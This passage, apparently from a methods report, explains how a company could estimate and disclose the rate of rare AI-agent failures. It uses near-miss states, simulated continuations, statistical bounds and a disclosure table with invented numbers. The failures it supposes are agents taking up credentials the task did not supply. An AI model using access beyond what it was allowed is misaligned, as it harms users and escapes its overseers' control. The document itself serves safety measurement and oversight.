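A company with several agents could compare predictions with outcomes across all of them in the same way. Suppose the continuations predict 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 failures for five products, and the logs contain 3, 2, 4, 13 and 26. The totals are 40 predicted failures and 48 real ones, a ratio of 1.2 with an upper limit of 1.6. The predictions also rise and fall roughly with the outcomes. For a sixth product with a similar simulator, a factor of 1.6 would be easier to defend than one based on two failures.

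The evaluator should compare predicted and actual failures for each product as well as in total. If the product with 5 predicted failures had 26 and the one with 20 had 4, the overall ratio of actual to predicted failures would still be 1.2, but the simulation would be a poor guide to which product was safer. The evaluator should also check whether the continuations predict failures better than the number of near misses does. If they don't, the company could save the cost of running them.

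### What to disclose

A reviewer should be able to recompute the estimate and its bound without asking the company for more data. For the invented data, the report would need to include:

| Item | What the company would report |
|---|---|
| Entry rule | The first step at which the agent's input contains a credential that the task did not supply, with the definitions of session, failure and end, and the date when the company fixed them |
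| $N$ | 100,000 sessions, with the period, the model version, the mix of tasks and any missing logs |
| $K$ | 40 near-miss states, with the detector's estimated recall and how the company measured it |
| Selection | Continuations from all 40 states, or else each state's chance of selection, and any states the company couldn't restore |
| Per-state counts | 50 runs from each state, with 0 failures from each of 30 states, 5 from each of 8 and 30 from each of 2, plus each session's user and real ending |
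| Bound method | Gamma method at 95% with a largest score of 1, chosen before the results, giving 5.5 per 100,000 before any allowance for simulator error |
| Simulator evidence | 2 real failures compared with 2.0 simulated, a ratio between 0.12 and 3.6, plus any other tests and the factor used |
| Unseen states | No limit on how dangerous they could be, and a separate bound of 3 per 100,000 for failures that bypass the entry rule |

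The per-state counts are among the most important items to report and the easiest to leave out. A reviewer who knew only that 100 of 2,000 continuations had failed would probably treat the continuations as independent and get a relative standard error of 0.19 instead of 0.45. Reporting which customer each state came from matters for the same reason, since several dangerous states might come from one customer. If the logs contain private data, the company can replace customers' names with numbers and let an outside reviewer inspect the states under a confidentiality agreement.

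Minarick and Kukielka set a good example by publishing a description, a data sheet and two event trees for each of the 169 precursors. This allowed INPO to recalculate the probabilities event by event, and readers could see that much of the disagreement was about the chance of repairing particular systems. The programme also tested its screening by rereading a tenth of the reports. According to ACRS, this turned up four more precursors, which suggested that the original search had found about 83% of the precursors. Waymo described every contact, but its models of human drivers are proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the simulations.

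The company should also list any other entry rules, simulators and bound methods it tried, with their results. Otherwise a reviewer can't tell whether 5.5 was the planned bound or the lowest of several.
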